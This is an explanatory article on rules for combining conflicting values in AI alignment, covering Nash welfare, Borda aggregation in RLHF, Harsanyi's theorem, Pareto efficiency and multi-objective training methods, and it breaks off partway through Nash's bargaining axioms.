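# Nash welfare, leximin and Pareto efficiency as rules for combining conflicting values in AI alignment

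## One model, several sets of values: how the problem is set up

In AI alignment, the problem of combining conflicting values arises when one AI system has to serve people who disagree about how it should behave, or when its developers train it on competing goals. Exact rules for doing this come from social choice theory, which studies how a group gets from many preferences to one decision, and bargaining theory, which studies how parties share the gains from an agreement. The best-known rules maximise the sum of everyone's utilities, their product (Nash welfare) or the utility of whoever is worst off (maximin, which leximin refines). Pareto efficiency is a weaker requirement that rules out an outcome only when some alternative would help at least one party and hurt nobody.

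### From a policy to a list of utilities

For example, a hospital might want a chatbot to answer patients' questions about medicines. Its patients fall into two groups. Group 1 wants full, direct answers with doses and interactions. Group 2 fears mistakes and wants warnings and a referral to a pharmacist. The hospital can choose among three behaviours, and the groups value them as follows.

| Behaviour of the chatbot | Group 1 | Group 2 |
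|---|---|---|
| A: all the detail, no warnings | 10 | 1 |
| B: the detail with a warning, and a referral for risky medicines | 6 | 4 |
| C: a short general answer and a referral every time | 4.5 | 4.5 |

If the groups cannot agree, the hospital launches no chatbot and each group gets 0. Bargaining theorists call the pair (0, 0) the disagreement point. We also assume that a point of utility is worth the same to both groups. The sum is then highest for A, Nash welfare is highest for B, and maximin selects C.

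The general set-up has the same parts. A policy is a rule that gives, for each prompt or situation, the probability of each possible response. A party is whoever or whatever has a utility that the rule counts. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, write $R_m(s,a)$ for the reward that party $m$ gets when the model gives response $a$ to prompt $s$, and average it over the prompts that come in and the responses that the policy $\pi$ produces:

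$$V_m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\; a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\left[R_m(s,a)\right].$$

With $M$ parties, each policy therefore yields a utility vector $(V_1(\pi), \dots, V_M(\pi))$. A welfare function turns that vector into a single number, so the developer can rank policies.

Economists call this the welfarist approach. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026), a paper on judging the outcomes of games, states the premise that once the individual payoffs are fixed, the payoff vector contains everything that matters for the social decision. A welfare function therefore cannot reflect, for example, that group 2's fear rests on a false belief or that group 1 has a legal right to the information, unless somebody has already built those facts into the utilities.

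The feasible set contains every utility vector that some available policy can produce. If the hospital lets the chatbot follow A on a random half of the questions and C on the rest, the groups get (7.25, 2.75) on average, the midpoint of their two vectors. Mixing A, B and C in different proportions produces every point in the triangle with their vectors as corners. The feasible set is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

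This still holds when the model takes many steps and its early actions change what it faces later. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible lists of these frequencies form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions. Each party's expected return is the sum of the frequencies weighted by that party's rewards. Because these returns are linear in the frequencies, the possible utility vectors also form a convex polytope.

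Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach a similar result for a single model that chooses between pairs of options. They assume that each person's utility is a linear function of known features of the response. A model's welfare effects can then be written as one vector. The set of vectors that some parameter setting can reach, or come arbitrarily close to, is again a convex polytope. The developer therefore doesn't need to choose randomly between two models to reach a point between them, because a single parameter setting can reach that point or come arbitrarily close to it. A real network is less flexible than the theory assumes, so its feasible set may be smaller and less regular.

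Anyone applying these rules must first choose who the parties are. Zhong and colleagues treat a party as a lasting source of preferences, either one person or a stakeholder group represented by several annotators, and they take the list of parties and their weights as given. A training objective can also be a party. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a public Anthropic dataset in which some annotators compared responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A model that must trade helpfulness off against harmlessness formally faces the same problem as the hospital. So does a developer who is unsure which moral theory is correct and scores the policies under each one, although it is much harder to say what a point of utility means for a theory than for a patient.

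Developers can avoid part of the conflict by personalising the model for each user, but this does not help when one decision affects several people. For example, Wojtowicz and colleagues test their methods on preferences about who should receive a donated kidney, among other cases, and that decision cannot be made differently for each user.

### How human feedback becomes a policy

The usual way to train a language model on people's preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the recipe that made RLHF standard, which OpenAI used to train its InstructGPT models. The researchers hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those examples. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, and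 the researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which output people would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

The statistical core is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns scores into choice probabilities. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the form in general use. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

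$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A response that scores 1 higher than the other has about a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that scores 2 higher has about an 88% chance. Training picks the scores that make the recorded choices most probable by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, summed over all pairs of a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, and a learned reward has no natural zero.

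The reinforcement learning step usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the model that it started from, the reference model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) writes the total reward as

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{PM}} - \lambda_{\text{KL}}\, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{policy}_0),$$

where $r_{\text{PM}}$ is the reward model's score and $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution over responses has moved from the old one. If training reached the exact optimum, the probability of each response would be its probability under the reference model times $\exp(r/\lambda_{\text{KL}})$, rescaled so that the total is 1. The experiments used $\lambda_{\text{KL}} = 0.001$. At that value a reward gap of just 0.01 between two responses would multiply their relative odds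 by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Training runs usually stop well short of the optimum, but the direction is clear: reinforcement learning can blow up a small difference in the fitted scores into a large difference in behaviour.

RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Lambert describes it as the main tool for teaching preferences, used alongside imitation of examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes post-training aimed at the values in a written constitution, and it still lists "preference selection" among the jobs of paid crowd workers. A constitution does not remove the problem of conflicting values, because someone has to draft it and a person or model has to decide what happens when two of its principles conflict.

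### The voting rule inside pooled training

The reward model is trained on prompts, pairs of responses and labels, with no record of who made each comparison. This would do little harm if all annotators shared one standard and differed only by mistake. But *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper on the method, reported significant disagreement between labelers who understood the task in much the same way. Ouyang and colleagues also said that their procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

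When annotators really disagree, fitting one score per response still combines their judgments in some way. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, summarize a growing literature by saying that loss functions act as implicit aggregation rules. For the Bradley–Terry loss, that rule is the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it.

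The proof is short, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give it in full. Fix a prompt. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$, and let $D$ be the distribution from which the developers draw responses for comparison. The Borda score of $y$ is its average share of wins against a randomly drawn rival:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\left[P(y \succ z)\right].$$

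Suppose that there are unlimited comparisons and that every response may take any score at all. Training then minimises

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z \sim D}\left[P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)\right].$$

The derivative of this loss with respect to $r(y)$ is $D(y)$ times the average over $z$ of $\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - P(y \succ z)$. At the minimum $r^*$ it must be zero for every response, which gives

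$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\left[\sigma\big(r^*(y) - r^*(z)\big)\right].$$

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of $r^*(y)$ for every response, so one response has a higher learned reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. This result is older than language models, and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for RLHF. Real reward models must generalise from few comparisons with a limited set of parameters, so they follow the Borda ranking only approximately, and some can even misrank a pair on which all annotators agree.

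Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda rule tends to reward broad acceptability. Suppose 55% of annotators rank three responses X, Y, Z and the other 45% rank them Y, Z, X. On average, X wins 55% of its comparisons with the other two responses, Y wins 72.5% and Z wins 22.5%. Borda therefore puts Y first even though a majority prefers X to Y, and many people would call that a sensible compromise. But the result depends on which responses happened to be sampled. Without Z, X would have beaten Y by 55 to 45. Including near-copies of one answer can shift the scores in the same way.

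The count also doesn't measure how much each annotator gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less. As an invented example, suppose 80% of users each lose 0.1 points of utility from seeing the information and the other 20% each gain 5. Including the information would raise average utility by 0.92 points, but answers that include it would lose four out of five comparisons.

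Zhong and colleagues give a clear example of how pooling loses information. Two parties, each half of the population, face three responses with utilities (1, 0), (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1). One party ranks the responses in that order and the other in reverse. If developers pool the two parties' comparisons, every response beats every other exactly half the time. The three responses then have equal Borda scores and equal fitted rewards, and the optimal policy under the drift penalty is the reference model. In a finite sample, chance will favour one response slightly, and reinforcement learning may then push the model towards an extreme that leaves one party with nothing. If the developers keep the party labels and fit two reward functions, Nash welfare and maximin both select the middle response. The plain sum still can't separate the responses, because the utilities of each add up to 1. In this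 example, the developers therefore need both the labels and a rule that takes account of how utility is spread between the parties.

The hospital's patients have the same two opposed rankings, with group 1 ranking the behaviours A, B, C and group 2 ranking them C, B, A. Suppose a share $q$ of the annotators come from group 1, and each annotator always chooses the behaviour their own group prefers. Then A has a Borda score of $q$ against the other two behaviours, C has $1-q$, and B has one half whatever $q$ is. Pooled training picks A if group 1 supplies more annotators and C if group 2 does. B never wins outright, and the utilities in the table don't affect the result.

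More data of the same kind would not help because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, with one comparison from each annotator, a population that is indifferent between two responses looks just like one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Under mild structural conditions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to recover the different types of annotator and how common each is. The developer can then optimise any welfare function. Developers can remove the obstacle at moderate cost by changing how they collect and label feedback.

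### Three games, and three things named after Nash

Researchers describe this problem as a game in several different senses. In a bargaining game, the players are the parties, who negotiate over one shared policy. The feasible set contains everything they could agree on, and the disagreement point is what they get if talks fail. In practice, the developer works out which agreement would be reasonable and trains the model accordingly, without any actual negotiation.

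An adversarial game has the policy on one side and, on the other, an imaginary opponent who looks at the policy and then names the party by whose utility it will be judged. The opponent always names the party that does worst, so the policy's best play solves

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{m} V_m(\pi),$$

which is maximin. The opponent is a mathematical device, and no party needs to be hostile to any other.

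A reporting game begins earlier, when the parties decide what to tell the developer. A procedure is strategyproof if no party can do better by misreporting its preferences, and Wojtowicz and colleagues look for alignment procedures with this property. Borda is not strategyproof. In the example with X, Y and Z, the 55% who like X best can make X win by pretending to rank Y last. Y's score then falls from 72.5% to 45% and Z's rises to 50%, while X's stays at 55%.

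Nash welfare and Nash equilibrium are different ideas, both named after the mathematician John Nash. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing strategy alone. It is a prediction of what self-interested players will do, and the result can be bad for all of them. Nash welfare is a score for an outcome, calculated by multiplying the parties' gains over the disagreement point, and its definition doesn't involve strategies. The two can appear together, as in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, which uses Nash welfare to measure how good a game's outcomes are.

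Nash learning from human feedback is named after the Nash equilibrium, not Nash welfare. As Halpern and colleagues describe it, the method drops the reward model and lets two policies compete. A policy's payoff is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers its response to its rival's, and training moves towards the equilibrium of that contest. The players are the policies, and the people whose values conflict affect the result only through their averaged votes. The method's worst-case welfare guarantee is the best possible for anonymous comparisons of this kind, but it concerns average utility, not the product of utilities. In Zhong and colleagues' case, every response wins half of its comparisons, so every policy is an equilibrium strategy, and Nash learning does not favour the response that gives both parties one half any more than ordinary RLHF does.

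## Pareto efficiency and weighted sums

One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good for every party and better for at least one. A feasible outcome is Pareto-optimal, or efficient, if no feasible outcome dominates it, and the Pareto frontier is the set of all such outcomes. Economists sometimes call this condition strong Pareto optimality, to distinguish it from weak Pareto optimality, which requires only that no feasible alternative make every party strictly better off.

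The two conditions differ only when some party is indifferent. Suppose the hospital also considers a behaviour D, which gives all the detail in a brusque tone and is worth (10, 0.5). A dominates D, because group 1 gets the same and group 2 gets more. But D is weakly Pareto-optimal, since no behaviour gives group 1 more than 10.

Leaving D aside, the hospital's frontier consists of the line from A to B and the line from B to C. The third side of the triangle, from A to C, lies inside the frontier. For example, the half-and-half mix of A and C, at (7.25, 2.75), is worse for both groups than following A on a third of the questions and B on the rest, which gives about (7.33, 3).

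Efficiency settles little else. A, B and C are all Pareto-optimal, so the criterion doesn't rank them. If two parties divide ten points and waste none, every division is efficient, including (10, 0). More generally, a policy that is one party's unique favourite is Pareto-optimal, however bad it is for everyone else. Adding parties usually makes the test even easier to pass, because an alternative can rule out a policy only if it leaves none of them worse off.

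An efficient outcome is also not necessarily better than an inefficient one. For example, A is efficient and the half-and-half mix of A and C is not, but A does not dominate the mix, because group 2 gets nearly three times as much from the mix. The criterion still helps a developer find improvements without judging whose values count for more.

### Which weights pick which outcome

A developer who wants a single answer often multiplies each party's utility by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and picks the outcome with the highest sum. If all the weights are positive, that outcome is Pareto-optimal, since any outcome that dominated it would have a higher sum. If a party has zero weight, the chosen outcome may be only weakly Pareto-optimal. For instance, A and D tie when all the weight is on group 1.

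The converse needs a convex feasible set. On such a set, every Pareto-optimal outcome maximises some weighted sum. To see why, let $U$ be the feasible set, let $u^*$ be a Pareto-optimal vector in it, and let $Q$ contain every vector, feasible or not, that gives each party strictly more than $u^*$. No vector in $Q$ is feasible, so $U$ and $Q$ are two convex sets that don't overlap. The separating hyperplane theorem then supplies weights $w$, not all zero, and a constant $c$ such that

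$$w \cdot u \;\le\; c \;\le\; w \cdot q \qquad \text{for all } u \in U,\; q \in Q.$$

If a party's weight were negative, raising that party's utility in $q$ without limit would push $w \cdot q$ below $c$, so no weight can be negative. Since $Q$ contains vectors arbitrarily close to $u^*$, $w \cdot u^*$ must be at least $c$. So nothing in $U$ has a higher weighted sum than $u^*$. On a curved frontier some of these weights may have to be zero, but on a flat-sided set like the hospital's, positive weights always suffice.

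For the hospital, let $w$ be the weight on group 1 and $1-w$ the weight on group 2. The scores are $1+9w$ for A, $4+2w$ for B and 4.5 for C. A scores higher than B when $w$ is above 3/7, and B scores higher than C when $w$ is above 1/4.

| Weight on group 1 | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.50 | 5.00 | 4.50 | A |
| 0.35 | 4.15 | 4.70 | 4.50 | B |
| 0.20 | 2.80 | 4.40 | 4.50 | C |

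The thresholds come from the slopes of the frontier. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) explains that a weighted sum picks the point where the frontier's slope matches the weights. Between A and B, group 1 loses 4 points for every 3 that group 2 gains. The weighted loss equals the weighted gain when the weights on groups 1 and 2 are in the ratio 3 to 4, so the threshold is $w = 3/7$.

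This makes weights an awkward control. As $w$ falls past 3/7, the choice jumps from A to B. At exactly 3/7 every mixture of the two ties, so no weights single out the point halfway between them, (8, 2.5). With the drift penalty used in RLHF, the share of the time the chatbot follows each behaviour changes gradually as the weights change. Suppose the reference model follows each behaviour a third of the time and the penalty coefficient is 1. With weights of one half each, the optimal chatbot follows A about 51% of the time, B 31% and C 19%. The groups then get about (7.75, 2.57), slightly inside the frontier.

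When the set of options is non-convex, there can be Pareto-optimal outcomes that no weighted sum selects. Suppose the only options are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). All three are Pareto-optimal, and many people would choose the compromise, (4, 4). But if the weights add up to 1, its weighted sum is always 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5, so no choice of weights selects it.

If lotteries are allowed, however, tossing a coin between the two extremes gives each party an expected utility of 5, which dominates (4, 4). Whether weighted sums give the wrong answer therefore depends on whether expected utilities are what matters. Averages may be a fair summary for a chatbot that answers thousands of questions, but in a single decision about an organ or a piece of land, the coin toss leaves somebody with nothing, and (4, 4) may still be the better choice.

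### Harsanyi's theorem

A developer needs a further reason to use the same weights for every decision, beyond the fact that every point on the frontier has its weights. The economist John Harsanyi gave one in 1955. His aggregation theorem concerns a planner, such as a government or an AI developer, who chooses on behalf of a group. The theorem has four premises.

1. Each party ranks lotteries over outcomes in line with expected-utility theory. The ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and it satisfies independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one the party prefers. Each party then has a utility function whose expected value reproduces the ranking. As *Measure of Morality* (2025) states, this function is unique except that one can multiply it by a positive number and add a constant.
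2. The planner ranks the same lotteries and obeys the same axioms.
3. If every party is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner. This is Pareto indifference.
4. Everyone uses the same probabilities. Statements of the theorem often leave this implicit.

It follows that the planner's utility function $u_0$ is a weighted sum of the parties' functions plus a constant:

$$u_0(x) = \sum_i a_i\, u_i(x) + b.$$

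Pareto indifference alone allows zero or negative weights. To guarantee that positive weights exist, we also have to assume that the planner prefers one lottery to another whenever some party does and no party has the opposite preference.

According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, which led later authors to supply other proofs. In outline, if two lotteries give every party the same expected utility, all parties are indifferent between them, so the planner is too. The planner's expected utility therefore depends only on the vector of the parties' expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries averages their vectors, and because the planner obeys expected-utility theory, it also averages the planner's expected utilities. A function that preserves averages in this way is linear, apart from a constant, so the planner's expected utility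 is a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities plus a constant.

Other welfare functions fail this test. For example, the product of the groups' utilities is 10 for A and 20.25 for C, which average about 15.1. But the half-and-half mix gives the groups expected utilities of 7.25 and 2.75, whose product is about 19.9. A planner who ranks policies by the product of expected utilities therefore violates the second premise.

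*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) identifies this theorem as the usual technical argument for aggregating preferences in alignment, but criticises the practice on practical, political and foundational grounds. How strongly the theorem supports aggregation depends on how one interprets its weights and whether one accepts its premises.

The theorem shows that weights exist, but not what they are. Because anyone can rescale a party's utility function, the same planner can have equal weights on one scale and very unequal weights on another. If the hospital recorded group 2's utilities on a scale ten times larger, equal weights would select C instead of A. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) notes that no version of the result could guarantee equal weights unless the scale of the utilities had some meaning of its own. A defender can reply that this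 is a reason to argue openly about the weights, and that every planner who satisfies the premises has some weights, even if nobody wrote them down.

The same paper proposes averaging the parties' choice probabilities to avoid comparing scales. But in the hospital example, if group 1 always chooses A and group 2 always chooses C, equal averaging produces the half-and-half mix of A and C, which is not Pareto-optimal.

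Amartya Sen and John Weymark made the related objection that Harsanyi's utilities describe choices between gambles and may not measure well-being. If a patient is very cautious about risk, her utility function flattens out at high levels, but this may reflect her dislike of gambling rather than a smaller benefit from good outcomes. Adding such functions would not be utilitarianism in the ordinary sense. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) traces a debate on the theorem's ethical meaning that runs from Sen's papers of the 1970s to 2016. The objection is perhaps less damaging for an AI developer, because the theorem still restricts how a planner can combine preferences, whatever the added quantity is called. But it means the theorem alone does not show that the AI should maximise total welfare.

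Critics also question whether a group must obey expected-utility theory. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that when two people have equal claims to one indivisible good, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them directly. Yet under expected-utility theory, a planner who is indifferent between the two recipients must also be indifferent between tossing the coin and choosing one directly. One reply is to count the fair procedure as part of the outcome. Another is that a planner who values the toss for its own sake would have a reason to toss again after the coin landed.

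The theorem assumes that all parties share the same probabilities, which is probably false in many alignment problems. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that the theorem fails if the parties use their own subjective probabilities. Suppose two groups must share 10 points, and each is 90% sure that its own forecast about some event will prove right. Both would rather give all 10 points to whichever group is right than split them evenly, since each then expects 9 instead of 5. But a planner with fixed equal weights is indifferent, because the total is 10 either way, and one with fixed unequal weights would rather give everything to the group with the larger weight. To prefer the bet, the planner would need weights that depend on which forecast came true.

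*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if a planner violates the Pareto condition only slightly, the planner's utility is still close to a weighted sum.

### Approximating the frontier with trained models

Nobody can list every policy that a language model could follow, so developers train several models and plot their scores on each objective. The most direct method is to train one model for each of several sets of weights. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, did this for summaries of Reddit posts, with quality and brevity as the objectives. The two conflicted in 60% of their 92,858 pairs, where people judged the longer summary better. They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B with quality weights of 0.8, 0.65, 0.5, 0.35 and 0.2. A frontier drawn through such scores shows only the best models trained so far, and better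 ones may exist.

This takes a lot of compute when there are many users with different weights. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes two approaches that need less. In the first, known as rewarded soups, a developer trains one expert model per objective and then averages the experts' parameters, using the desired weights, to produce intermediate models without more training. In the second, the developer trains a single model that takes the weights as an input. Rewarded soups works only if a model with parameters halfway between those of two others also behaves like a good compromise between them. This can fail because neural networks are not linear.

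Developers can also set minimums for some objectives and maximise another. If the hospital requires at least 2.5 for group 2 and then maximises group 1's score, it gets (8, 2.5), the point that no weights could single out. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a training method that works directly from pairwise comparisons. In an artificial problem with a known frontier, policies trained on one objective, on the comparisons where both objectives agreed, or on a weighted combination all missed large parts of the frontier. Maximising one objective with a minimum for the other came close to the whole frontier. However, somebody has to choose the minimums, and one that is too high may be impossible to meet.

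Chebyshev objectives start from the ideal point $z$, which lists the best that each party could get on its own. They minimise the largest weighted shortfall from it:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_i \; w_i \big(z_i - V_i(\pi)\big).$$

In the example with (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), the ideal point is (10, 10). Equal weights select (4, 4) because it leaves each party 6 points short, while each of the other two options leaves one party 10 points short. In the hospital example, the ideal point is (10, 4.5), and equal weights select (8, 2.5), which leaves both groups 2 points short.

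The maximum has two drawbacks. It has sharp corners, which make gradient training difficult, and it ignores everything except the largest shortfall. For instance, (4, 4) and (4, 9) tie, although the second dominates the first. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation, here written for utilities:

$$\mu \log \sum_i \exp\!\left(\frac{w_i\,(z_i - V_i(\pi))}{\mu}\right).$$

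Every shortfall now contributes to the objective, so (4, 9) beats (4, 4). *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, varying the objective's weights finds all Pareto-optimal policies and excludes those that are only weakly optimal.

The parameter $\mu$ sets how smooth the approximation is. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the objective approaches the original maximum as $\mu$ goes to zero and behaves like a weighted sum as $\mu$ grows. In the three-point example, with both weights set to one half, the smoothed objective selects (4, 4) when $\mu$ is below about 6 and one of the extremes when $\mu$ is larger.

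A developer rarely knows the true ideal point and has to estimate it during training. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies that take weights as an input, uses a moving estimate. Smooth Chebyshev training was the most robust method tested on the benchmark's strongly non-convex problems, measured by how much of the utility space the resulting policies dominated.

### Gradient methods and where they stop

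The methods so far fix a formula and then optimise it. Another family looks for a change to the model that helps every objective at once. Each objective has a loss $L_i$, which is lower when the model does better, and a gradient $g_i$, the direction in which that loss rises fastest. The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) finds the weighted average of the gradients with the smallest length,

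$$\min_{c} \Big\| \sum_i c_i\, g_i \Big\|, \qquad c_i \ge 0,\;\; \sum_i c_i = 1,$$

and moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters and two losses, with gradients (4, 1) and (−1, 1). The plain sum is (3, 2), and a small step against it lowers the first loss but raises the second. The shortest weighted average is (0, 1), with weights 1/5 and 4/5, and a small step against it lowers both losses equally. When the shortest weighted average is zero, the point is called Pareto-stationary. No small step from there improves every objective to first order, so the algorithm stops.

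Comparing the gradients of every objective takes a lot of computation for a model with billions of parameters. He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, proposed a shortcut called PAMA. It uses advantages, which measure how much better a response scored than expected, and sets negative ones to zero. It then finds the weighted average of the advantages that is closest to zero, which is the smallest advantage because none are negative. A response with advantages of 3 for humour and 1 for length is therefore reinforced with strength 1, and a response that is no better than expected on at least one objective is not reinforced.

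He and Maghsudi tested PAMA on models from GPT-2, with 125 million parameters, to LLaMA-2 7B. They trained LLaMA-2 to give harmless and long responses, and PAMA did better on both objectives than a fixed weighted sum. But length was an objective in all three of their experiments, and it may not conflict much with being positive, funny or harmless.

They also prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto-stationary point, which they describe as a point where no objective can improve without another getting worse. That description fits Pareto optimality, a stronger property. If every loss were a convex function of the parameters, a stationary point would at least be weakly Pareto-optimal, because it would minimise a weighted sum of the losses. But neural network losses are not convex, and stationarity is only a local property.

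Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-Decoupled*, give an example with two parameters:

$$L_1 = \theta_1^2 + (\theta_2 - 1)^2, \qquad L_2 = 20\left[\exp\big((\|\theta\|^2 - 1)^2\big) - 1\right].$$

Both losses are zero at (0, 1), so they do not really conflict. But $L_2$ and its gradient are zero everywhere on the unit circle. At (1, 0), putting all the weight on $L_2$ makes the weighted average of the gradients zero, so the point is Pareto-stationary. Yet $L_1$ is 2 there and could be 0 without increasing $L_2$. In their run, plain MGDA stalled near the circle in this way.

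Something similar can happen to a language model that almost always responds the same way. If the hospital's chatbot almost always follows D, it almost never tries A, so the gradient for switching to A is tiny for both groups. Training may then barely move the chatbot away from D, even though A dominates D.

MGDA-Decoupled divides each gradient by the current loss before choosing the weights, so an objective with a large remaining loss and a shallow slope gets more weight. In the two-parameter example, it reached the shared optimum in 265 steps, compared with 1,201 for equal weights. The gains on language models were much smaller. Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2b-it for instruction following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness, and had GPT-4o compare its answers with the best-rated answers in the dataset. Wins minus losses rose by 2.3 percentage points overall relative to the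 starting model. On the individual objectives, the method beat equal weights by 0.3 to 0.7 points. These four objectives overlap considerably, so this was not a demanding test of how the method handles conflict.

Another response is to let one objective get worse for a while. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Compromise* that reaching a better compromise may require a minority objective to lose before all the objectives can gain. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, calculates an advantage for each objective at every token. If one objective's advantage is negative but the others' combined advantage is positive, the method moves the negative advantage closer to zero, and almost to zero when the combined advantage is large.

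They trained Llama-3.1-8B to be helpful and harmless, with equal weights, and had DeepSeek-V3.2 score its answers on both. Its answers averaged 7.49, compared with 7.03 for a method based on MGDA and 6.18 for rewarded soups. But a model trained on only one of the two objectives beat both of those methods with 7.13, and a 1-billion-parameter version trained with their method scored 7.56, slightly more than the 8-billion one. The judge's scores may therefore be a poor guide to the overall quality of the answers.

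Another worry is that how much the formula shrinks a loss depends on the other objectives' gains, not on the size of the loss. With two equally weighted objectives and the sharp settings that worked best, the formula would reinforce a response with advantages of +1 and −3, whereas a plain sum would discourage it. Tan and colleagues prove that this effect fades as training converges, but their proof assumes that the potential gains to the other objectives run out.

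*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) compares nine existing methods, including the weighted sum, smooth Chebyshev, MGDA and PAMA, by training small models on maths problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, accuracy ended at 0.54 when it was the only reward, but at 0.36 under a plain weighted sum of all three. Under smooth Chebyshev it ended at 0.44, but answers were several times longer than with the new method Lu and Jiang propose. Under MGDA, accuracy fell 0.42 from its peak, and PAMA failed to learn, perhaps because so few responses scored better than expected on every objective. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of method, since the same training on Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved all three objectives under most methods, although PAMA failed there too.

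Lu and Jiang explain part of this with a simple law. A small training step improves an objective if its reward has a positive covariance with the combined score, meaning that responses with high combined scores also tend to do well on that objective. In the hospital example, the equal-weight sum is highest for A and lowest for C, while group 2 has the opposite ranking. If the chatbot starts by following A, B and C equally often, the covariance for group 2 is negative, so the first steps of training make that group worse off.

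The paper's method, COVER, raises an objective's weight whenever this covariance falls below a target. With the highest covariance target tested for accuracy, the final accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base rose to 0.44, the brevity score fell from 0.96 to 0.86, and the weight on accuracy grew to 74% of the total. Much of the improvement therefore came from giving accuracy more than its original equal share of the weight.

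## Nash welfare: maximising the product of gains

Nash welfare multiplies the parties' gains over the disagreement point. If party $i$ gets $V_i(\pi)$ from a policy and $d_i$ without an agreement, the policy's Nash welfare is

$$N(\pi) = \prod_{i=1}^{M} \big(V_i(\pi) - d_i\big).$$

The hospital's two groups both get 0 without a chatbot, so the product of gains is 10 for A, 24 for B and 20.25 for C. Mixing B with A or C lowers the product, so B has the highest product in the triangle. The formula only makes sense for policies that leave nobody below the disagreement point, because two losses would multiply to a positive number.

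Taking the logarithm gives the same ranking in a more convenient form:

$$\log N(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \log\big(V_i(\pi) - d_i\big).$$

Each party's gain now has diminishing returns, so raising a gain from 1 to 2 adds as much to the sum as raising one from 5 to 10. The sum of logarithms is also concave, so on a convex feasible set any local maximum is the overall maximum.

### Nash's axioms and his proof

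In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked how much two rational people should each expect to gain from a chance to cooperate. He set out conditions that any reasonable answer should meet (textbooks usually list four) and proved that only the product rule meets them all.

- **Pareto optimality.** The solution wastes nothing. Nash needed only the weak version, which rules out an outcome if both parties could do strictly better.
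- **Symmetry.** If the feasible set stays the same when the parties swap places, they get equal gains. Nash read this as equal bargaining skill.
- **Invariance to rescaling.** Multiplying a party's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change which outcome the rule selects. Nash built this into his definition of utility and did not list it separately.
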